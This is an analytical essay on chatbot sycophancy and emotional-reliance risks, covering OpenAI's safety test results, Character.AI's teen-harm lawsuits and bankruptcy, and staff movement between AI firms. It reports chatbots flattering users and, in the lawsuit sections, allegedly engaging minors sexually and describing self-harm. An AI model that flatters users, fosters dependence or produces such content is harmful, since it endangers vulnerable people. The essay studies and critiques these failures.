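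| What the conversation suggests | Share of weekly users | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as clinicians judged | Automated score of GPT-5, August and October versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. Some people belong in more than one row.

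Several mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Their figure covers everyone whom a flattering chatbot might push towards a crisis, while OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs of one in a given week. A company needs OpenAI's kind of count to plan its crisis responses, but it also needs the broader figure to decide how flattering its chatbot may be.

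The automated scores look better than the clinicians' judgements. The October model scored 97% on emotional reliance, which suggests that it almost never answered badly. But the clinicians found only 42% fewer bad answers from it than from GPT-4o, or 58 for every 100 from the older model. OpenAI may have used different conversations for the two tests, and it chose difficult ones on purpose. Still, if the automated judge is more lenient than clinicians, a model could pass the release test without being good enough.

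The August score also shows why a specific test is valuable. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy reliance, but the August version met the company's standard in only half of these hard conversations. After OpenAI began measuring the problem directly, the score nearly doubled within about ten weeks.

The most recent detailed results concern long conversations, which had been a weakness of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

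These are large gains, but OpenAI gives no starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave either 40% or 10% of answers bad. In October OpenAI had already claimed more than 95% reliability in long conversations. No score above 95% can rise by half, so the new tests must have been different or harder. The results cover only self-harm and violence, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 flatters people less or makes fewer of them dependent.

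### Code Orange

In the same month as these estimates, Nick Turley wrote to staff about winning more daily users. He called the situation a "Code Orange" and wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen".

HH had done well on a very similar measure, because people who tried it were more likely to come back each day. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", and there are harmless ways to reach the memo's target of 5% more daily users, such as answering faster or attracting people who have never tried ChatGPT. The target becomes dangerous when a flattering model is the easiest way to reach it. By October the company had a sycophancy test to guard against that choice and a written promise to take testers' doubts seriously, neither of which it had in April.

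The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" whose goals included more personalization (eWeek, *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red'*). Turley wrote that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to feel "even more intuitive and personal" (Fox Business, *OpenAI's Sam Altman issues 'code red' to bolster ChatGPT's quality*).

Personalization can encourage sycophancy. OpenAI said in its postmortem that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that they wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often when a matching profile of the user came just before the question. This was the largest effect they measured from anything a company adds after training. Memory can also make an assistant much more helpful, so companies should probably keep it and run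 sycophancy tests with it switched on.

In December 2026 OpenAI changed its main target. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its president, Greg Brockman, had told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. This could weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, because subscribers pay the same however long they chat. Advertising strengthens that incentive, and OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast. Brockman also asked staff to plan for six months instead of two years. Facebook needed two years to discover that removing its filters against clickbait made people less active, so a company planning six months ahead could easily miss a similar effect.

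### Did publication fail?

The published research probably did reach OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-4, among other assistants, and thanked the company for model access and free credits. OpenAI says it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers had cited the experiment by Williams and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the engineers who built HH had read the papers, but the Model Behavior team identified the problem as sycophancy before the release.

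The papers may have made the danger look smaller than it was. Sharma and colleagues found only a modest preference for agreement, and choosing answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy. An engineer who knew these results could reasonably have expected users' votes to add a little flattery that the main reward would limit.

Anthropic's 2022 test might not have changed the decision either. One of the models that Yang and colleagues studied sided with the user about 92% of the time after each of its last three stages of training. If GPT-4o scored as high, HH could not have scored much worse than GG. Sharma and colleagues asked models to comment on the user's own work, which is much closer to the soggy cereal café case. OpenAI could have run that test on both versions before the launch, and the Model Behavior team would then have had a number to weigh against the A/B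 test.

Good tests don't remove sycophancy. Anthropic has measured it for longer than almost anyone, yet it reported in 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the conversations about relationships that the company studied and 38% of those about spirituality, according to Willison's blog. A company also has to decide how much flattery it will accept and what it will give up to have less.

OpenAI faced that choice when it went back to GG. By then it knew that users' votes had encouraged flattery, and Altman had admitted that the problem went back more than one update. It kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding, perhaps expecting to fix the flattery within weeks. Not knowing about the problem may partly explain why OpenAI released HH, but it can't explain why it returned to GG. OpenAI has since promised to stop launches over a model's behaviour, but its safety reports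 of October 2025 and May 2026 give no example of it doing so.

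## What happened to what Character.AI learned?

When OpenAI overruled its testers, the testers, the test results and the product all stayed in one company. Character.AI's knowledge, by contrast, has been split up twice. Its founders developed their ideas at Google, took them to the startup and returned to Google three years later. The startup is now bankrupt, and its remaining staff, its code and its users' chats are due to go to different places.

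### Why Google held its chatbot back

Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind nearly all current language models, worked with Daniel De Freitas on a Google chatbot called Meena. Google presented Meena in January 2020 but did not let the public try it, citing safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives kept refusing as the chatbot improved, and that they told the researchers at least once that it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer was unhappy with the decision and left in 2021 to found Character.AI with De Freitas, according to Huxiu's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). He later said that large companies saw too much "brand risk" in launching anything fun.

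Google's refusal was cautious, but it taught the founders little about safety. In its stated reasons, Google didn't explain who might get hurt or how to prevent it, so the founders had no cause to look out for a 14-year-old who talks to one character for months. People who think their employer is only protecting its reputation are also unlikely to heed its warnings after they leave.

More specific warnings followed. In January 2022 Shazeer, De Freitas and other Google researchers published a paper on LaMDA, Meena's successor. They noted that people might attribute a personality to such a system, and that someone could use it to manipulate them. In December 2022 Google's safety experts warned executives in a presentation that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and well-being", and that some who became too dependent might believe the AI was sentient. The New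 York Times reported on the presentation in August 2023. Google's executives had heard about emotional reliance 20 months before they paid for Character.AI's technology.

### A startup with young users

Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. People could talk to characters that other users had made, including fictional heroes and supposed therapists, or create their own. In 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion, and people downloaded its mobile app more than 1.7 million times in its first week, Huxiu reports.

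The service was open to American teenagers from the age of 13. In October 2024 the company wrote that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. This suggests that nobody held those posts for about the service's first year and a half, although other employees may have done some of the work.

### The deaths and injuries in the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become attached to a character based on *Game of Thrones*, that it had sexual conversations with him, and that he had withdrawn from his family and was messaging it moments before his death. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023, sued in September 2025.

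Two Texas families had sued in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had described self-harm to a 17-year-old boy with autism and expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents, after he complained about limits on his screen time. His mother later testified to Congress anonymously. She wrote in her statement that she had found out in time to follow an ambulance to a mental health hospital, "instead of a mortuary following a hearse" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). The other family alleged that the app had exposed their daughter to sexual content from the age of nine.

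No jury has tested these allegations. Saved chats can show what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but not what would have happened if the teenager had never used the chatbot.

Character.AI expressed sorrow over Setzer's death and announced new safeguards on the day Garcia sued. In court it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

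The distinction is useful to other companies because they can look for the same design defects in their own products. But Conway was only deciding whether the case could continue, and other courts don't have to follow her. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the two companies had agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the families' cases. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that no jury or appeal court would decide the question in Garcia's case, and that employees would not have to explain their decisions in open court.

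Governments continued to pursue the company. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued on 8 January, accusing Character.AI of exposing children to unwanted sexual advances while it promised that their safety was a "top priority". The company's chief executive told the bankruptcy court that 46 states and territories were investigating Character.AI by October, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026).

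### The safety changes, and whether they worked

| Date | What Character.AI changed |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Raised its age rating in Apple's app store from 12+ to 17+, according to Garcia's complaint |
| October 2024 | Added a crisis-line message for users who mention self-harm, a reminder after an hour of use, and stricter limits on content for minors |
| December 2024 | Introduced a separate model for under-18s |
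| March 2025 | Offered parents a weekly email about their child's time on the app and most-used characters |
| November 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s |
| 2026 | Announced more help for users who mention suicide or self-harm, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users |

Character.AI made its biggest change after a year of lawsuits and amid growing pressure from regulators (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then ended chat for them altogether by 25 November. They could still use other features, such as making stories with the characters. The company called these steps "extraordinary" and "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

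The claim was fair at the time. Less than three months later, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters. Meta may have followed Character.AI's example, but it was also days away from a trial over child safety, so the timing doesn't show that it learned from Character.AI.

Child safety advocates praised the ban, but it raised doubts about how Character.AI would identify minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Little public evidence shows what the ban achieved. Nearly a year later, KQED reported, citing the company's legal filings, that the platform had about 12 million monthly users, including at least 2 million children, and that people spent about two hours a day on it. Many children had evidently stayed, though they may have been making stories instead of chatting. The count of children probably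 misses those who had given a false age.

Character.AI was well placed to check whether teenagers moved to the story feature or left, and whether new "adult" accounts appeared on the same devices in the weeks when teenagers' accounts became inactive. If many such accounts appeared, a rival planning a similar ban would know to improve its age checks first.

The company also promised in October 2025 to set up and fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on the safety of AI entertainment. Such a lab might have preserved some of what Character.AI had learned. The company's bankruptcy announcement a year later, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), didn't mention it.

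### What Google took in 2024, and what it left

The August 2024 licensing deal came five months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion and received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language models, so the startup could still use them. Google also hired Shazeer, De Freitas and, according to press reports, about 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees. The app, its users, their chats and most of the staff stayed with Character.AI.

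M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, called the deal a "hackquisition". He argued that under normal regulation Google would have bought Character.AI, as Microsoft would have bought Inflection and Amazon would have bought Adept, two AI startups that made similar deals. Buying Character.AI would also have made Google the owner of a company with legal liabilities. As a licensee, Google could argue that Character.AI was a separate company whose app it had never designed or managed.

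Conway did not accept that this was enough to end the case against Google, and she let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of the product and knowingly helped Character.AI cause harm. The settlement ended Garcia's case before a jury could decide whether a company that takes a startup's founders and technology also takes on some of the responsibility.

After the founders left as part of the deal, other people had to fix the product they had designed. All the safeguards in the table except the new age rating came after their departure. Google got the founders' experience of making characters people wanted to talk to, but Character.AI learned most of what it did about protecting teenagers too late for the deal to include it.

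Google made Shazeer a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of AI models. In June 2026 he moved to OpenAI (Haranas, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*, 2026), where he became head of architecture research, which deals with the basic design of models (Sina, *Transformer之父NoamShazeer离开谷歌加入OpenAI*, 2026). He may well have firm views on what went wrong at Character.AI, but neither company appears to have hired him for those views.

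### Why the company went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, an American form of bankruptcy in which a company keeps operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. Character.AI listed its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026).

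In a sworn declaration, the chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, the struggle to become profitable and investors' worries about the lawsuits, KQED reported. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put more weight on the cost of developing the product.

What other companies learn from the bankruptcy will depend on its main cause. If lawsuits ruined Character.AI, then neglecting safety is expensive, but if computing costs did, a rival may conclude that it only needs cheaper models. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. PYMNTS reported figures for January to August 2026 in which computing cost about $1.7 million a month more than the company took in, which would explain only part of that loss. Neither report shows how much of the rest went to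 lawyers, so we can't tell from them which cause mattered most. Lawsuits can also hurt a company without adding to its legal bills, by scaring off investors whose money would have kept it going.

### Disney's bid

Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Disney had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025. Disney objected that chatbots were imitating its characters without permission and that some of them were harmful to children. A year later, Disney hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer, according to Сизов's *Disney хоче найняти більшість працівників збанкрутілого стартапу Character.AI* (2026). Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that the two companies also signed a services agreement on 18 September 2026, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy.

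Disney then bid $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) summarises a Wired report that Disney had asked the startup to file for bankruptcy and particularly wanted its trust and safety technology, such as filters that stop a conversation from moving towards self-harm. A bankruptcy court can let a buyer take assets free of most claims against the seller, so Disney could get the tools without the lawsuits.

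If the report is right, a large company was willing to pay for safety tools that another company built after being accused of harming children. That is unusual, and it suggests that such tools have market value even when the company that made them has failed.

Disney budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's staff, according to Lang's *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (2026). This is nine times what it bid for the licence and claims. Disney agreed to offer jobs to at least 60 employees, most of the workforce, for a total of about $60 million a year, so the budget would cover three years. The great majority of those who had received offers accepted, Сизов reports. Some of these employees presumably know why the company built each safeguard and which attempts failed. But their pay would average $1 million a year each, and Disney is probably paying mainly for their skill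 with AI models. It has not committed to running the chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *Disney’s Bid Includes Job Offers for at Least 60 Character.AI Workers* (2026).

### The sale of the app and the chats

Character.AI needed a different buyer for the app, and on 14 November it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company created in Delaware the day before, to open the bidding at $10 million. The bid covered the app, the AI models, users' chats and Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

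In a draft sale contract, Character.AI left out all nine conditions that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set for handling users' data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed on 16 November added formal statements by Character.AI about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these lapse when the sale closes. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules that would apply after the sale, and the contract required a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

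On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains their objections. The sale covered chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had written about suicidal thoughts or eating disorders, and the company had assigned risk scores to users it had flagged. The terms would have let the buyer resell all of this.

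The court accepted Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder later that week, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Dupré reported that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs raised its bid to $24.7 million in cash, and other benefits brought the total to more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) also reported the cash figure. Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court has yet to approve either sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

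The terms had improved by then. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to Smirks and Pangs, and that the buyer was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards. That commitment is reassuring only if the court or the final contract makes it binding.

### Where the safety knowledge goes

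If the court approves both sales, the main parts of Character.AI will be divided like this:

| Part of Character.AI | Who gets it |
|---|---|
| Most of the staff | Disney |
| Training and safety code | Disney, under a non-exclusive licence |
| App, finished models, and adults' accounts and chats | Smirks and Pangs |
| Under-18s' accounts and chats | Neither buyer |
| Liability for past conversations | The bankrupt company, under the contract of 16 November |

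Suppose Character.AI had a rule that after midnight characters couldn't message a user first, introduced because of what happened to one 15-year-old. Disney would get the code and perhaps the engineer who wrote it. Smirks and Pangs would run the app and could see how adults behave late at night, but the engineer would be working for Disney. Neither company would get the 15-year-old's chats, which showed why the rule was necessary. Each would have part of the lesson, and neither could easily check whether the rule had worked.

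Smirks and Pangs needs this knowledge more urgently, because it will run the chatbot for millions of people. According to the attorneys general, the November contract required it to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer. It may hire others, and Disney's offers don't cover everyone, but if it recruits a new safety team, it will have to relearn much of what the old team knew.

The under-18 chats are a harder problem. The attorneys general had good reason to keep them from an investment firm's new company, since the children who wrote them never expected a sale. But the chats are also some of the best evidence of how companion chatbots affect teenagers, including those who came to no harm and would never appear in a lawsuit. When Character.AI announced the auction results, it didn't explain what will happen to these chats. The state investigations probably oblige the company to preserve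 relevant records for now. Once the cases end and the company no longer exists, someone would have to pay to store the remaining chats securely, and deleting them would be cheaper.

Test results and incident reports are less private, so they would be easier to save. Bidders may already have seen some of this material. The attorneys general wrote that Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures that it had not shared with the court, the states or its users. The runner-up, Immersive Holdings, may therefore know a good deal about how the product failed, but bidders in such sales usually have to sign confidentiality agreements, so it may be unable to tell anyone.

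## Do people who change employers bring safety lessons with them?

Disney has offered jobs to most of Character.AI's staff, who know a good deal about what went wrong there. It is hard to predict whether Disney will use that knowledge, but researchers have a name for when companies gain knowledge from the people they hire, "learning by hiring," and have studied it for decades, often in the semiconductor industry.

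### What other industries learn by hiring

Researchers often trace ideas through patents, which cite the earlier inventions they build on, to see whether a company starts using an engineer's old inventions after hiring that engineer. *Recruiting for Ideas* estimates that firms increased their use of a new recruit's earlier inventions by about 202%, so a firm that would otherwise have used them ten times used them about thirty times. But the recruits' own work accounted for almost half of the increase, so their colleagues were responsible for only about ten of the twenty extra uses. The recruits also stayed important for surprisingly long, which suggests that colleagues are slow to absorb what a newcomer knows.

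In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) studied when firms gain knowledge from the engineers they hire, using the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to firms abroad. Knowledge was more likely to transfer if the new employer relied less on its own past technology, the engineer's expertise was far from what the employer already knew, and the engineer worked outside the employer's core technology. Hiring was therefore more useful for exploring new areas than for strengthening what a firm already did well.

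If chatbot companies work the same way, someone who moves from Meta to OpenAI should have the most influence on work OpenAI has never done, such as selling advertisements, and less on how it trains its models, because it already has strong experts and its own methods there.

People also carry commercial knowledge between employers. *Learning from Those Who Left* (2013) cites research in which semiconductor firms adopted product-line strategies from the people they hired. Patents are much less useful for tracing safety lessons, because a safety lesson often leads a company not to build something, which leaves nothing to patent.

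### The former Meta staff at OpenAI

In late 2025, The Information counted about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer on LinkedIn and had previously worked for Meta. That was about a fifth of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 employees.

The count relies on what people write about their own careers, and it doesn't show what they did at Meta, which employs lawyers and data-centre engineers as well as people who work on ranking posts. Some also worked elsewhere between Meta and OpenAI. Any company that grows so fast in Silicon Valley will hire many people from the area's largest employers, so we would need to know how many of OpenAI's staff came from Google or Amazon to judge whether the number from Meta is unusual.

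OpenAI staff were worried about Meta's influence. Fidji Simo, a former head of the Facebook app, became OpenAI's chief executive of applications in the summer of 2025. At her first staff meeting, she acknowledged that she and many others had come from Meta, and said she wanted to do things differently at OpenAI. Two employees described the meeting to The Information, which reported that not everyone was reassured.

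An internal OpenAI task force once asked staff whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads OpenAI CEO Altman once called dystopian*. Current and former employees said many recent projects resembled Meta's growth tactics. They also reported signs that engagement measures were taking priority in the later stages of training, which shape how ChatGPT talks. ChatGPT had begun ending many answers with several suggestions for what to ask next, and the company wanted people to come back daily rather than weekly.

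Simo can't have started all this. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had opposed the intense focus on user growth, which reportedly contributed to her departure in 2024. OpenAI released the flattering HH version of its model in April 2025, before Simo arrived. Other people from Meta were already there, so the timing doesn't rule out Meta's influence. But a company that wants more daily users and runs A/B tests can arrive at follow-up suggestions on its own.

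The influence is easier to see in advertising. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported that OpenAI was expanding its advertising business with people from Meta. Song and colleagues would expect a company to learn the most from this kind of hiring, because OpenAI was new to advertising and Meta earns nearly all its revenue from it.

### Five careers

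Some people who changed employers had worked directly on how products affect their users:

| Person | Earlier work | Work at the new employer | Time in the new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | Head of the Facebook app | Ran OpenAI's products and business | About a year, including three months' leave |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Machine learning and responsible AI at Facebook | Led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks | Under a year, then moved to other jobs at OpenAI |
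| Tom Cunningham | Experiments and content moderation at Meta and Twitter | Data science, then economic research, at OpenAI | About two years |
| Chloé Bakalar | Chief ethicist at Meta | AI ethics lead at OpenAI | Less than a year |
| Andrea Vallone | Research at OpenAI on users in distress | Anthropic's alignment team | Since January 2026 |

Simo had the most power to apply what she had learned. During her time at OpenAI, the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, but it also set a target for more daily users and began testing advertisements. Outsiders can't tell which of these decisions were hers, or whether Facebook's experience influenced them. According to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026), she went on medical leave in April 2026 and became a part-time adviser in July, after Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken over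 product strategy.

Quiñonero Candela founded Facebook's Applied Machine Learning team and later led the technical strategy for Responsible AI there, according to his biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier*. MIT Technology Review profiled him as the man who "got Facebook hooked on AI". In an extract in Towson University's *Joaquin Quinonero Candela*, the magazine's reporter argued that his expertise had accelerated Facebook's growth. She also wrote that his team ended up focusing on bias because reducing it helped Facebook avoid regulation that might hamper growth, while the company's leaders weakened efforts against misinformation, also to protect growth.

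If she was right, he had seen firsthand how a growth target can limit a safety team. At OpenAI he became Head of Preparedness, a job focused on catastrophic risks. That experience was useful for the job but not the main qualification. In 2025 he left the role to work as an intern on AI for healthcare, and then became head of recruiting.

As a recruiter, he could influence what experience OpenAI looked for. In a talk to the OpenAI Forum, he praised a "culture of doers" with "no sitting around asking for permission". He was telling candidates about autonomy, and most jobs go better without constant requests for approval. But a safety check before a release means asking for permission, so people who join for that culture may need convincing that it should be an exception.

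Cunningham was the lead author of the 2024 workshop paper on ranking, which warned that short tests can mislead a company about the long-run effects of a change. His CV shows that he was working at OpenAI when the paper came out, and it also lists extensive work on experiments and model behaviour with language models.

So one of the people who best understood the weakness of short A/B tests was at OpenAI more than a year before it approved HH partly on the basis of such a test. By then he had moved to economic research. His advice may have improved other decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the team behind HH consulted him. Hiring an expert doesn't ensure that he takes part in the decisions that most need his expertise.

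Bakalar's job at OpenAI was closer to her old one. She had spent six years at Meta, where she led its AI ethics programmes and applied their principles to Facebook and Instagram, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. At OpenAI she worked on model development and on how people interact with AI, and she left in July 2026. A person familiar with her role said she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist. *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no plans to replace her directly.

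OpenAI replied that several research teams deal with ethics, rather than one person or team. Bakalar had also told a conference that ethics was everyone's responsibility. Sharing the responsibility makes sense, because a lone ethicist is easy to ignore. But if no one replaces her, her former colleagues will have to apply whatever she taught them about Meta without being able to ask her. *Recruiting for Ideas* suggests that this is difficult, since recruits remain important long after they join.

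Fortune (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, also left in July. Ramesh lists Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and a former head of mission alignment, among those who left. When several people leave at once, a company can lose track of what it learned from each of them.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic, and from Meta to OpenAI

Vallone is the person most likely to have taken a safety lesson to a rival. She spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded its Model Policy research team and, in her last year, led its research on how models should respond to emotional dependence and mental distress. She now reports to Jan Leike at Anthropic, who left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticised it at the time for putting new products ahead of safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

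A safety research lead who left OpenAI for Anthropic described her subject as "a question with almost no established precedents" (Field, 2026, *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*). That is fair if she meant that there was little detailed guidance on what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. But the problem itself had precedents. For example, OpenAI's own staff had worried about Replika users in 2020.

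Her new job is similar to her old one, and Anthropic can study the results that OpenAI has published. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic has changed a test, a training method or a release because of her. She may have had a large effect that Anthropic hasn't described. To confirm her influence, an outsider would need something like a new test for emotional reliance that Anthropic credited to her work, along with evidence that Anthropic hadn't already planned the test.

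Engagement specialists have moved as well. Meta's paper about engaging AI characters (Nie and colleagues) lists two authors now at OpenAI and one at Elon Musk's company xAI, all of whom did the work while at Meta. One of the two at OpenAI is a joint second author, who probably knows the method in detail, including failed attempts left out of the paper.

The list doesn't show what these people do now, or whether either company uses Meta's method. OpenAI could also learn the method by reading the paper. All three presumably know the paper's warnings, such as that thumbs-up votes tend to reward flattery. If one of them is in a meeting where somebody proposes using those votes as a reward, Meta's experience could make OpenAI's model safer.

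### Hitzig's resignation over advertising

Some people share a lesson publicly when they leave. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned the same day. Two days later, The New York Times ran her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

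Hitzig, a researcher who quit OpenAI over advertisements in ChatGPT, warned that the company could follow Facebook's path (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*). She argued that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but that these promises eroded. The US Federal Trade Commission found that changes Facebook had presented as giving people more control over their privacy gave them less. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles, but feared that later ones would not, because advertising would create "strong incentives to override its own rules".

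She didn't object to advertising in itself, but she worried about what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, often because they thought it had no hidden agenda. CNN (2026) quoted her warning that OpenAI lacked the tools to understand, let alone prevent, the ways ChatGPT might manipulate people. Adler gives a similar reason for OpenAI's 2021 ban on erotica.

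Before the test, OpenAI promised that advertisements would appear below ChatGPT's answers, be clearly labelled and not influence the answers. It also promised to keep them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics, and not to share users' chats with advertisers. But OpenAI would use people's current and past chats to choose advertisements unless they switched this off, and Meta's experience with like counts suggests that few people will do so.

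OpenAI does not appear to have answered Hitzig directly. Altman defended advertising that week, but he was replying to Anthropic, which had mocked chatbot advertising during the Super Bowl. He wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", and that advertising would bring AI to people who can't afford a subscription. Hitzig had considered that argument. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she called advertising or excluding poorer users a false choice, and suggested that profits from one group of customers could pay for another's access.

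Altman's assurance was about what OpenAI intends to do, but Hitzig asked what would hold it to those intentions in a few years, so the first advertisements can't show whether her prediction was right. OpenAI has since tried to attract advertisers with new tools and lower prices. This is the kind of pressure she expected, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken any of its promises.

Hitzig based her comparison on public evidence, so she didn't need inside knowledge of Facebook. She may have had some anyway, because Cunningham's CV lists a 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT that he wrote with her and others. Another former OpenAI employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already said in June 2024 that OpenAI and others had adopted Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", according to The Spokesman-Review.

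The day before Hitzig resigned, Mrinank Sharma announced that he was leaving Anthropic, where he led the Safeguards Research Team. He was the lead author of Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and he planned to take a degree in poetry. Within a month, Anthropic had gained an expert on emotional reliance and lost one on sycophancy. If Sharma stays with poetry, he won't take his expertise to another AI company.

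### Do engagement methods travel more easily?

People who know how to raise engagement can quickly prove their worth to a new company. A job applicant can say that a feature raised retention by 8%, and a manager can imagine repeating that result. A safety worker's best result may be a feature that never launched, which is harder to put on a CV. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of people's work was one factor in whether other firms hired them away. Companies can only hire on that basis if they can see the quality of the work.

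Confidentiality agreements make the difference larger. They typically forbid people who leave a company to reveal or use its unpublished information, such as source code, test results, users' conversations and launch plans. Former employees may still use their general skills and experience, and California, where many of these companies are based, generally won't enforce a contract that stops people from working for a competitor.

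Suppose the product manager at Lantern, the invented companion app, joins a rival. If she suggests testing warmer goodbyes, the rival will have its own results within a week or two and won't need Lantern's. But if she argues that characters should never beg users to stay, her new colleagues may ask how many people lost sleep as a result, and Lantern's answer is in a confidential file. The rival could gather its own evidence, but it would have to survey users for months, perhaps while the harm continues.

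In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect someone who warns a competitor, and it may not cover a report about a character that begs users to stay, because that may be legal.

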